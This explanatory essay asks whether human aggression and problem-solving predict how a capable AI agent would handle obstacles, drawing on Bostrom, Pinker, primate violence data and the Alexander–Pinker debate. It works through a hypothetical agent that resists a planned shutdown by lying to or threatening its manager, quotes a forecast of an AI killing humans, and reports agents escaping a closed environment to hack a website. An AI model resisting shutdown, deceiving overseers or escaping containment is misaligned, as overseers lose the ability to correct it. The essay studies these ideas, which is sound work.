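# Can human problem-solving predict how a capable artificial agent would overcome obstacles?

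## What does it mean to predict an artificial agent from human behaviour?

An artificial agent is a computer system that picks its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a chess program, which can act only on the board, and a software agent that reads a company's email, writes code and runs it. An agent's capability is how well it can achieve its goals across many situations, whatever those goals are. An obstacle is anything that gets in the way of an agent's goal, such as a locked door, a rule, a person or a planned shutdown.

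There is little evidence about how a highly capable artificial agent would deal with obstacles, because the agents people worry about most do not exist yet. Many people who want to predict their behaviour therefore reason from humans, the one kind of capable agent with a long record. Humans lie and threaten to get past obstacles, and some kill, so these people infer that a capable machine would do the same.

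### The form of the inference

Written out, the reasoning has three steps.

1. Humans who meet an obstacle of a certain kind often respond in a certain way.
2. A capable artificial agent resembles humans in some respect.
3. So a capable artificial agent will probably respond in that way too.

Predicting an artificial agent from human behaviour is an argument from analogy. In the standard form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), a source resembles a target in known respects and has some further feature, and one concludes that the target has that feature or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support for it varies greatly. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for an idealised fluid match the equations for twisting under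 load. In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they also had living creatures. The resemblances were all real, but Reid had no reason to think that moons and rotation bring about life.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse called the similarities between source and target horizontal relations, and the connections within each, especially causal ones, vertical relations. Reid's analogy had many horizontal relations but almost no vertical ones.

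In the argument about machines, the horizontal part is easy to come by. Humans and capable agents both make plans, and both can learn. The difficulty is vertical: what makes people lie or threaten when something blocks them? Suppose it is that they compare plans and see that a lie will work. An agent that compares plans then shares the cause, and the inference has some force. Suppose instead that it is fear, or anger at an insult, or worry about standing in a group. An agent could then plan as well as any human and share nothing that matters. The inference is only as good as the shared cause behind the resemblance. (Most human acts have several causes at once, so the honest answer will often be that an agent shares some of them.)

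Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, put the problem into a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). In it, an imaginary Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. A sceptic replies that someone who has watched many humans sleep can expect the next human to sleep about eight hours, but should be less confident about a cat and less confident still about death. Plato reasonably answers that if humans are the only sleepers anyone has watched, they may still provide the best estimate for the cat, even if it is a poor one. The sceptic responds that once the inner workings differ, people cannot agree on which past cases count, since life resembles both a cycle of sleep and waking and a candle that burns down and stays out.

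Predicting a capable agent raises the same problem. The agent resembles a person in some ways, a chess program in others and perhaps a large company in still others, and these comparisons yield different forecasts. The sceptic proposes reasoning about the internal process instead, though he admits this is hard and leaves wide uncertainty. Both speakers seem partly right. Human behaviour can serve as a first estimate when little else is available, but people should rely on it less as they learn how the agent works.

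### Goals, intelligence and what they have to do with each other

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve something else. If a woman buys a plane ticket to see her sister, the visit is her final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. When the agent is a machine, "wants" means that the system selects actions that tend to lead to the outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

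The plane ticket example comes from *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. People on an aeroplane bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere and expected a ticket to get them there. *Instrumental convergence* warns that it would be silly to conclude that they must all have an inborn drive to buy tickets. In the same way, a machine could protect itself from shutdown without having a survival instinct.

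Two theses about goals recur throughout the debate, and both are usually stated as the philosopher Nick Bostrom put them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. For example, two equally skilled accountants might use their skill to different ends, one to keep a hospital solvent and the other to hide a fraud. Bostrom's own examples are stranger, such as an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

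By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This helps him answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning and lack whatever it takes to grasp them. This answer depends largely on his definition. A reader who counts moral insight as part of intelligence will reject the thesis as worded, but can still accept that a formidable planner might lack that insight, and planning is what matters for getting past obstacles. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it does not make every combination of intelligence and goals easy to build.

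Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. For example, people with very different aims file tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly all of those aims, and nobody supposes that they have a drive to file. Power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, is the most general of these shared goals, and researchers have tried to prove mathematically when agents would seek it. At best, the claim holds for most goals, not all. Arbital points out that someone who treasures a particular oak will not cut it down for timber, however many other goals the timber would serve.

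### The agent and the manager

Suppose a software agent must finish a project, but a manager plans to switch the agent off before it finishes. The planned shutdown is an obstacle, and so is the manager, insofar as he is the one who can carry it out or call it off.

A shutdown can be an obstacle even for an agent that doesn't value its own existence. If the agent's goal is a finished project and nobody else will finish it, a shutdown on Thursday means failure. Bostrom argues that under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents with no final goal of surviving would still care about survival as a means to their goals. But this depends on the conditions. If a second copy of the agent takes over the work on Friday, for example, the shutdown may not be an obstacle.

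The closest human counterpart is an employee whose manager plans to fire her before she finishes her task. She could use five kinds of methods to overcome this obstacle.

| Kind of method | What the employee might do |
|---|---|
| Cooperate | Ask for two more weeks and offer to take on a job that nobody else wants |
| Go around | Work through the weekends and finish before the date, or find another department that will adopt the project |
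| Deceive | Tell the manager that an important client insists on her staying, when no client has mentioned her |
| Threaten | Warn the manager that she will expose his false expense claims unless he changes his mind |
| Use force | Shove him out of the office and bar the door |

The last two rows are both aggression, which means harming or threatening to harm whoever is in the way. Violence is physical aggression. Real behaviour often combines several kinds. A bluff, for example, is both a threat and a lie. She may also do none of these things and leave her job.

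Anyone who uses human behaviour to predict how an agent would respond to being shut down must first decide which humans to compare it with. People about to lose a job behave differently from people about to lose their lives, and neither group fits the agent well. A dismissed employee goes on living, with rent to pay and a reputation to look after. Shutdown also differs from death, because the agent's operators could start it again next month or run ten copies of it. Bostrom remarks that for software of this sort, the preservation of one particular copy need not matter much. The choice of comparison therefore shapes the forecast before any evidence comes in.

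### Three levels of prediction

We can forecast three things about the agent and the manager: that the agent will overcome the obstacle and finish the project despite the manager's plan, that it will use a certain kind of method, such as deception, or that it will do a particular thing, such as send a forged message from a client on Tuesday morning.

An agent's success can be much easier to predict than the steps it takes. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of a match against the chess program Stockfish 17. An ordinary player cannot predict its moves, since that would require playing as well as it does, but can easily predict that it will win. They expect that the more intelligent an agent acting in the wider world is, the harder its steps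 will be to predict and the easier its success will be.

Stockfish's success at chess is easy to predict because everybody knows its goal and the two sides start with equal forces. If it started without most of its pieces, it would lose to a competent amateur. A capable agent may likewise face an obstacle that no available plan can overcome, and outsiders may be wrong about its goal. A confident forecast that the agent will succeed therefore depends on knowing its goal and on its being capable enough to overcome that particular obstacle.

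Arbital recommends predicting an agent's behaviour in broad categories. It is fairly safe to guess that an agent will acquire resources, but a poor guess that it will mine them with pickaxes, because there are many other ways to get resources and any of them might be better. Bostrom similarly writes that one can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent instrumental goals, but "not the specific actions" it will take to do so.

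But the five kinds of method are much narrower than "acquire resources", and each competes with the other four. In another of Arbital's examples, a traveller could get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a ticket, but that is a bad plan if someone else sells one for $400. Similarly, showing that a threat would keep the agent running doesn't show that the agent would make one. One would also have to show that a threat would serve the agent's goals better than asking, working faster or lying.

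Human evidence looks most useful at this middle level, since people have tried all five kinds on one another for a very long time. It is also hardest to transfer here, because anger, shame and affection help to decide which of the five a person picks, and an agent may have none of these emotions.

### Bostrom's routes to a prediction

Bostrom thinks some prediction is possible even if intelligence and final goals can vary independently. He describes three ways to approach the motivation of a superintelligent agent, meaning one that far exceeds any human at reasoning about means and ends.

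One way to predict an agent is from the competence of its designers. If they can give it a lasting goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. If they have succeeded in making it accept shutdown, it will let the manager switch it off. This method uses facts about people, namely what the designers want and how good they are at their work, but not how people deal with obstacles.

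Inheritance from a human template, as Bostrom describes it, applies to whole brain emulation, a detailed copy of a human brain in software. Such a mind might keep the original's motivations, perhaps even after enhancement, though he cautions that the copying or later changes could corrupt them. To predict what an emulated employee would do about the manager, one would study the employee. This is the only one of the three routes that takes human behaviour as direct evidence. The evidence is relevant because copying the brain also copies the causes of the behaviour. Bostrom's 2012 argument does not settle whether language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, inherit from humans in some looser sense.

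The remaining way to predict an agent's behaviour is from convergent instrumental reasons. Someone who doesn't know what the agent's project is can still see that the agent will not finish it while switched off. Bostrom expects this way of predicting to become more useful as intelligence grows, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the reasons it has. He mentions humans mostly to illustrate a point or mark an exception, and his argument does not depend on observing them. However, the manager can conclude from this argument only that the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown, not whether it would make a polite request or forge an email.

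### The monster on the magazine cover

People who fill that gap by imagining themselves in the agent's place risk anthropomorphism, which means expecting human motives or methods from something that may lack what causes them in humans.

Bostrom illustrates it with a passage from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A creature with a completely different evolutionary history has no obvious reason to desire a human woman. Yudkowsky suspects that the artist never asked whether it would, because the artist saw attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, like her height, and so assumed the monster would be attracted too. In a separate essay, *Mind Projection Fallacy*, Yudkowsky treats this as one instance of a general error, in which people mistake a feature of their own minds for a feature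 of the world. Readers can make the same error in the manager's case. Being switched off seems dreadful in itself to a human reader, and it takes some effort to notice that the dread is the reader's own reaction.

Bostrom adds that an artificial mind could be less like a human than the alien monster is. The alien evolved, so we might expect it to care about food, injury or its offspring, and perhaps about reputation if its species is social. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake.

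Yudkowsky and Soares describe the opposite mistake, which they call mechanomorphism, in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, also on their book's website. It is the assumption that a machine without human feelings cannot do what those feelings help humans do. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, declared in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In February 1996 the IBM computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him for a long-term advantage, a kind of move he had thought only a human would make. Deep Blue had no passion for the game and only a crude way of judging a position. It found the move by searching an immense number of continuations, and in 1997 it won a match against him.

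So an act that comes from feeling or intuition in a person can have a different source in a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to be dangerous to humanity, but they reject the argument that AIs will turn on people because they resent unpaid work. They argue that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that underlies vengefulness in humans. A prediction that the agent will hate its manager fails for the same reason, unless someone can identify a cause of hatred in the agent. A prediction that the agent will lie to its manager is harder to dismiss, because lying may require only comparing plans.

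## When do humans use force to remove an obstacle, and when do they not?

Psychologists distinguish between reactive and proactive aggression. Reactive aggression is an angry or frightened response to a provocation, such as a driver punching the man who took his parking space. Proactive aggression is deliberate and aims at some gain, as when a nephew poisons his uncle to inherit a house.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues in *Two types of aggression in human evolution* that reactive and proactive aggression differ in what triggers them, in the brain pathways behind them and in how they develop. He thinks humans have a lower propensity than chimpanzees for reactive aggression but a similarly high propensity for proactive aggression. His *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021) cites a comparison in which one-on-one fights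 were a hundred to a thousand times rarer among humans than among chimpanzees or bonobos. If Wrangham is right, people who call humans peaceful and people who call them murderous are both partly correct, because they are thinking of different kinds of aggression.

Only proactive aggression is a way of solving a problem. A nephew who wants a house, considers how he might get it, and settles on poison is using aggression in this way. A driver who punches another man in anger may also clear an obstacle, since the man may then move his car, but the driver never considered asking him to move it.

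Real cases of aggression often mix anger and planning. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that the psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson dispute any strict division between angry and planned aggression, partly because the same person can show both. Someone seeking revenge, for example, may brood over an insult for months and then carefully plan a murder, so the goal comes from anger even though the method is planned. It still helps to ask separately why a person wanted someone out of the way and why he chose force.

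The execution of a bully is a fairly clear example of using force to remove an obstacle. Wrangham writes that in hunter-gatherer societies, the community often agrees first that a particular man should die. A chosen executioner, typically one of the man's relatives, then kills him in an ambush so that he has no chance to fight back. Because everybody agreed to the killing, nobody takes revenge. An executioner who acts without that agreement risks being killed next.

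### Attacking when it is safe

In 1991, Joseph Manson and Wrangham applied similar reasoning to violence between groups. Under their imbalance-of-power hypothesis, groups attack when they greatly outnumber the victim and so risk little.

The hypothesis grew out of observations of chimpanzees. A chimpanzee community splits into small parties to look for food, so a party of ten males may come across a lone male from a neighbouring community. Wilson and Glowacki (2017), in *Violent Cousins*, explain that the ten might kill him instead of just chasing him off because they can do it at little risk and his community then has one fewer fighter in the next dispute over territory. When both sides have many males, they mostly charge at and chase one another, and deaths are rare. Males also tend to avoid the edge of their territory unless they are in a large party.

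The main evidence comes from *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014), which pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities, watched for a combined 426 years, and from four bonobo communities. The chimpanzee records contained 152 killings. Observers saw 58, inferred 41 from strong evidence and suspected 53. About two thirds of the killings were attacks on another community. In those attacks where both sides could be counted, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders eight to one.

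Wilson and colleagues found that the rate of these killings rose with the number of adult males and with population density, but not with human disturbance. They were testing an argument some anthropologists had made, that people cause the killings by feeding the animals or damaging their forests. The data supported a model with only the number of males and population density 6.8 times as strongly as a model based on human impact. The highest rate was at Ngogo, a relatively undisturbed site in Uganda, and there were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site people had altered most.

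These statistics are somewhat fragile. When the researchers left out Ngogo, only density still had a clear effect. When they added the suspected killings or the bonobos, only the number of males had a clear effect. The finding that attackers usually have a large advantage is more reliable, because it describes the attacks and does not depend on a comparison of 18 communities.

*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Ngogo chimpanzee community split permanently in two. According to ASU News' *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026), researchers saw or confidently inferred seven attacks on adult males and 17 on infants between 2018 and 2024, all by one new group against the other. The attackers had lived alongside their victims for years. A similar split took place at Gombe in Tanzania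 in the 1970s, but Science Media Centre Spain's *The largest known group of wild chimpanzees splits up* (2026) points out that people had been feeding those chimpanzees. Nobody had been feeding the Ngogo chimpanzees, so that objection is weaker there.

A large advantage makes killing less risky, but the attacker still needs a reason to kill. Wilson and colleagues note that chimpanzees who tore infants away from their mothers sometimes appeared able to kill the mothers too but did not. Wilson and Glowacki point out that adult females are potential mates, so males would have something to lose by killing them.

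### Raids in small-scale societies

Human raiders also prefer victims who cannot fight back. Wilson and Glowacki report that most deaths in hunter-gatherer warfare come from ambushes. A group of men hides outside an enemy camp at night or in the early morning, attacks the first person or two to come out, and runs. Raiders seldom die. Open confrontations, which observers have called battles, usually stop after one or two deaths or serious injuries.

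Researchers still dispute how common deadly violence between groups is. Wilson and Glowacki cite data from 12 hunter-gatherer populations, where the median death rate from such violence was 164.5 per 100,000 people a year. Estimates of the median for chimpanzees range from 69 to 287. But the human rates ranged from zero to 1,000, so the median is a poor guide to any one society.

By contrast, the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg argued in 2013 that killing between groups was rare among mobile hunter-gatherers. They counted 148 killings in 21 societies. A typical society had four killings and three had none, but one had 69, nearly half the total.

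Wilson and Glowacki object that, by Fry and Söderberg's own count, 34 per cent of the killings were between groups, and that the share rises to 43 per cent if one includes 13 cases the two had set aside, such as family vendettas and the execution of outsiders. They add that many of the societies lived under a state or had been pacified by stronger neighbours. They also note that the count doesn't include how many people the observers watched, or for how long, so nobody can calculate a rate from the 148 killings.

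The last objection seems to me the most damaging, and it also rules out using the same count to show that such killing was common. The two sides are left to agree only that most of these societies had some killing, that the amount varied enormously, and that the attackers preferred surprise to a fair fight.

### Homicide rates and the long-run trend

The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) puts the world homicide rate at 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015. Regional rates differ about twentyfold, from 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia to 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, so the traits humans share do not determine how often they kill.

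Homicide figures mix planned killings with angry ones. Gang killings are probably the closest to problem-solving, since gangs often kill to remove a competitor or a witness. Global Issues' *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (2023) reports that organised crime accounted for 22 per cent of homicides worldwide and 50 per cent in the Americas. Killings at home differ from these, and homicide counts do not show how many were planned. Partners or relatives committed almost 60 per cent of the intentional killings of women in 2024 and 11 per cent of those of men.

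The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has fallen greatly over the centuries. National Geographic reports estimates that violence by other humans caused about 2 per cent of deaths among early humans, 12 per cent of recorded deaths in the medieval period and 1.33 per cent in the last century. Only the fall since the medieval period fits Pinker's argument, and the early figures rest on sparse remains and records.

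Falling homicide rates may not mean that violence in general has declined. Better medicine saves people who would once have died of their wounds, so the homicide rate can fall while the rate of attacks stays the same. Homicide rates also leave out war. The UN Statistics Division reports at least 48,011 documented civilian deaths in armed conflict in 2024, the most since at least 2015, and 37,163 in 2025. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study extreme risks, argued in 2016 that the largest wars are so rare and so deadly that a few decades without one cannot show that the danger has shrunk.

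The fall in homicide since 2015 looks real, but the homicide rate covers only one kind of violence. It leaves out nearly all imprisonment, which also removes people from others' way by force. States hold 11.6 million people in detention, according to the same UN report. Part of the decline may therefore reflect a change in who uses force, since a shopkeeper has less reason to use force against a thief if the police will deal with the thief.

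### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Some obstacles can fight back, such as a government with an army. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the violent ones.

Their explanation is that far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, because joining requires less skill and is usually less dangerous. A large crowd can stop the economy. It is also likely to include relatives and friends of the soldiers ordered to disperse it, so some of those soldiers refuse.

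Both methods have succeeded less often since 2010, and nonviolent campaigns have done much worse than before. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and about 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded in that period. Chenoweth suggests that recent movements have drawn smaller crowds and that governments have learned how to handle them.

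The comparison does not prove that nonviolence caused the higher success rate. Some movements take up arms because the government shoots unarmed protesters, and those movements might have failed with either method. The categories are also rough. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that riots occurred in many movements that researchers class as nonviolent.

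Who is choosing also matters. Nearly all these campaigns were weaker in arms than the government they opposed, so the imbalance-of-power hypothesis would predict that force would serve them badly. Many of the better-armed governments did use force.

### Intelligence, cooperation and crime

The available evidence suggests that more intelligent people use force less, although it covers only the ordinary human range of intelligence. This may count against the idea that people use force simply because they are clever enough to think of it.

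In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested how intelligence affects cooperation. They sorted volunteers into higher- and lower-scoring groups using a reasoning test. The volunteers then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate, but each can earn more in a single round by betraying the other. After each round, the same pair had a fixed chance of playing again.

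The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, the higher-scoring groups cooperated more over time, and the lower-scoring groups did not. The difference was strong where betrayal brought a gain now and a larger loss later. The higher scorers were apparently better at seeing, or acting on, that later loss, and not just nicer.

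The experiment is good evidence about how equals deal with each other when they expect to meet again. The players could not hurt each other, take each other's money by force or make each other disappear. An intelligent player with those options might have used them, but the experiment did not test this.

Crime records include people who did use force. Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström (2012) linked the test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men, mostly taken at 18 for military service, to later convictions for violent crime. Men with lower scores were more likely to have been convicted. Adjusting for the family's social and economic position barely changed the association.

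Comparing full brothers is a stricter test, because they share parents and usually a home. Among brothers, the association was roughly half as strong, with a coefficient of −0.10 instead of −0.19. Family background therefore explains a good part of the link, but apparently not all of it. Things that differ between brothers, such as a head injury or trouble at school, could still affect both the score and the crime.

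Conviction records also include only people who get caught, and intelligent offenders may be better at avoiding detection. Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested this in New Zealand in 1988, using teenagers' own reports of their offences. Teenagers caught by the police did not score lower on intelligence tests than those who had committed similar offences without being caught. This makes detection a less likely explanation for the link between low intelligence and youth crime. It is much weaker evidence about carefully planned poisonings, or about officials who order violence without breaking the law.

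### What the records leave out

Police records alone can't show how often people use force in property disputes, because nobody counts the disputes that are settled peacefully, such as when neighbours agree to move a fence. Suppose the police in a town record 40 assaults in a year that began as property disputes. If the town had 400 such disputes, people used force in one in ten of them, but if it had 40,000, they used force in one in a thousand.

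Almost all the human evidence overrepresents violence, because violent acts leave bodies, court files and historical accounts, while getting past an obstacle by asking, waiting or paying usually leaves no record. The share of obstacles that humans meet with force is therefore unknown. Someone who predicts an artificial agent's behaviour from famous murders and wars is relying on cases selected for their violence.

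The eight-to-one ratio in chimpanzee attacks has the same problem. It covers only encounters that ended in a killing, so it does not show how often eight males met a lone stranger and left him alone.

For chimpanzees, we can at least roughly estimate how often encounters turn deadly. Wilson and colleagues counted 62 observed or inferred killings between communities in 426 years of observation, about one every seven years. Wilson and Glowacki report that communities at two sites encountered their neighbours 0.67 and 0.94 times a month, or about eight and eleven times a year. If those sites are typical, there was about one killing for every 55 to 80 encounters. Most encounters were exchanges of calls between parties that could not see each other. Encounters were also rarer than they would have been if the chimpanzees had moved at random, which suggests that they often dealt with dangerous neighbours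 by avoiding them.

No comparable estimate exists for humans across the obstacles of ordinary life. It would probably be very low, since most people get through a week of queues, refusals and disagreements without hitting anyone. In reply to the 2014 chimpanzee study, the primatologist Frans de Waal similarly observed that humans in most places and at most times trade with their neighbours, marry them and let them pass (reported in Weiler, 2014, *tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees*).

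But some coercion goes unrecorded. A successful poisoning may look like a heart attack. Threats that work are especially easy to miss, because nobody has to carry them out. A shopkeeper who pays a gang every month, for example, never gets his windows broken. So although the records exaggerate how often humans use open violence, they may understate how often humans get their way through fear of it.

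### When humans turn to force

Planned force is most likely when the attacker expects to suffer few losses. Greater numbers, surprise or better weapons can each keep losses low, and the last two have sometimes let small groups conquer much larger populations. The attacker also has to expect little punishment afterwards, either because nobody can punish him or because the people who could are on his side.

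Force is also useful only if it solves the problem. Killing a rival for a piece of land may leave the land free, but a seller cannot make a sale by killing the customer. People who need someone's continued help have a reason to keep that person alive and willing to help. Players in the repeated games had a similar but milder reason not to betray each other.

Whether people use force also depends on their alternatives. A builder whose client refuses to pay can go to court, but a drug dealer cannot, and may have no way to collect that he trusts other than force. Two sides may also fail to reach a settlement that would leave both better off, a puzzle that the bargaining theory of war tries to explain.

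These conditions depend on the attacker's beliefs, which can be wrong. According to *Psychosocial Correlates of Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Protesters*, people prone to proactive aggression tend to overestimate their own power and underestimate the consequences. Some planned violence is therefore a poor solution that seemed good to the person who chose it. Reactive aggression can occur without any of these conditions. For example, an angry man may attack someone stronger than him in front of the police.

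The employee whose manager plans to dismiss her has almost none of them on her side. If she shoves him out of his office and bars the door, security will remove her within minutes, the company will still dismiss her, and she will lose her reference. She would risk almost nothing by asking for two more weeks.

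## Does human aggression come from intelligence or from evolution?

Humans are more intelligent than other animals, and they have killed, caged or driven out many animals that got in their way. Some people infer that a machine more intelligent than humans would do the same to humans. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this inference confuses intelligence with aggression, which humans got from evolution.

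Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), gave an argument with four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal.
2. The goal itself does not come from intelligence. In his words, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something."
3. Humans got their goals from natural selection, which is a competition. That is why human reasoning comes together with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources.
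4. Engineers design artificial intelligence, and natural selection does not. So a machine could have the intelligence without those goals.

In an earlier version, *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), he compared the fear of domineering machines to a worry that jets will one day swoop down and carry off cattle because they fly better than eagles. He added that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans.

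The claim that goals are separate from intelligence is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so Pinker and Bostrom start from nearly the same premise. Bostrom's warning that an intelligent machine might not be kind and Pinker's reassurance that it might not be cruel both follow from this premise. Pinker's four steps remove one reason for expecting aggression, but they give no reason to expect a machine to be harmless. His case for safety relies mostly on engineers, who he thinks will test their systems and build in safeguards, as they do with cars and table saws.

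### Women, elephants and testosterone

Pinker also argues that some humans are already intelligent without wanting to dominate. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he writes that people who predict disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence and overlook the possibility that AI will develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate civilisation. An essay on the website Human Progress quotes him as saying that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer.

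Women are about as intelligent as men and kill far less often, which is reasonable evidence that intelligence does not produce a desire to conquer. It is much weaker evidence about how an agent would treat an obstacle. The Human Progress essay concedes in a footnote that women still have a strong drive to stay alive and resist anyone who tries to change their goals. The employee whose manager plans to dismiss her may not want to run the department, but she may still lie to him about a client.

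The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They describe intelligence as an adaptation that, like horns or claws, does not itself create a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. A few species chosen as examples cannot establish that correlation, but they make it harder to claim that intelligence always brings a desire to dominate.

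Zador and LeCun go further than Pinker's point about dominance, saying that AI systems never needed to evolve a survival instinct either, so intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in a machine. AI systems may lack that instinct, but an agent could still protect itself in order to finish its work. LeCun has since said that engineers will design AI to resemble a brilliant employee who does not try to dominate. Such an employee could still want to keep her job until her project is done.

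### What Pinker has said since

The dispute became more public in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but stood by his view that most of the disaster scenarios are "preposterous", including the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. He said he was puzzled by Alexander's charge that he had dismissed fears of AI because the people who held them were male.

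Part of their disagreement is about capability. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observing it. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that newer AI systems have improved at many things together, and that Pinker had repeatedly doubted improvements that then happened. The systems that translate best, for example, also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. Alexander's argument seems stronger, but it doesn't show what a more capable machine would want. By Pinker's account, getting better at translation, poetry and forecasting doesn't give a system new goals.

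Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, decides that the remaining humans are "too much of an impediment", and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

That ending, however improbable, doesn't depend on an alpha-male psychology. People are in the way of the imagined AI's building project, and the AI has no rival to humiliate or rank to gain.

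Alexander and Pinker agree more on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026) notes in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

### An agent with nothing against anyone

The main reply to Pinker and LeCun is that a machine could harm people without any drive to dominate them. The journalist Jesse Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who fear AI have long argued that it could kill without malice. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* raised the same objection, accusing Pinker of ignoring instrumental convergence. Pinker's own comparison can illustrate the point, since a jet kills birds that get sucked into its engines even though it does not hunt them.

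Indifference can lead to harm in two ways. The harm may be a side effect, as in Pinker's example of an AI that keeps the water behind a dam at a set level by flooding a town whose residents were not blocking anything. Or the harm may be the method, as in *AI 2027*, where people are killed because they are an obstacle.

Pinker responds to both by calling such stories self-refuting, because they depend on humans clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but cannot understand a simple instruction. He says that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

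The point about testing has some merit, since developers test their systems and fix many faults. But they can lose track of what those systems are doing. Singal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI learned only from Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, that its agents had left a supposedly closed environment and hacked Hugging Face.

The point about misunderstanding is weaker, and it conflicts with Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence. An intelligent agent can balance the goals it has, but being intelligent does not give it new ones. If the agent controlling the dam has no goal concerning the town, it can understand that its owners don't want the town flooded and flood it anyway, just as a tax cheat understands what the tax office wants but doesn't comply.

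The software agent whose manager plans to switch it off on Thursday might have no fear, no anger and no wish to give anyone orders. If its only goal is to finish the project and it is indifferent to the manager's welfare, it still has the same reason to avoid the shutdown. Pinker's argument therefore doesn't show that the manager is safe.

But the agent's indifference to the manager doesn't show that he is in danger either. It gives the agent no more reason to hurt him than to help him, and the agent would still have to weigh a threat against the other methods.

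Suppose asking for two more weeks would give the agent a 60 per cent chance of finishing the project, and making a threat would give it a 65 per cent chance, even allowing for the risk that the threat backfires. Many employees would ask, because they would be ashamed to threaten someone for such a small gain. An agent that cares only about finishing the project would make the threat. If the figures were reversed, it would ask, with no temptation to threaten. Such an agent has no preference for harm, but it lacks the feelings that stop many people from harming others when doing so would work slightly better.

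The Human Progress essay disputes an earlier assumption in the reply, that the agent needs to have a finished project as its goal in this way. A chess program tries to win, but it doesn't resist being unplugged one move before checkmate, because its goal covers only the game. The essay proposes giving all AI systems similarly limited goals, such as doing a task only while they are running and always subject to further instructions.

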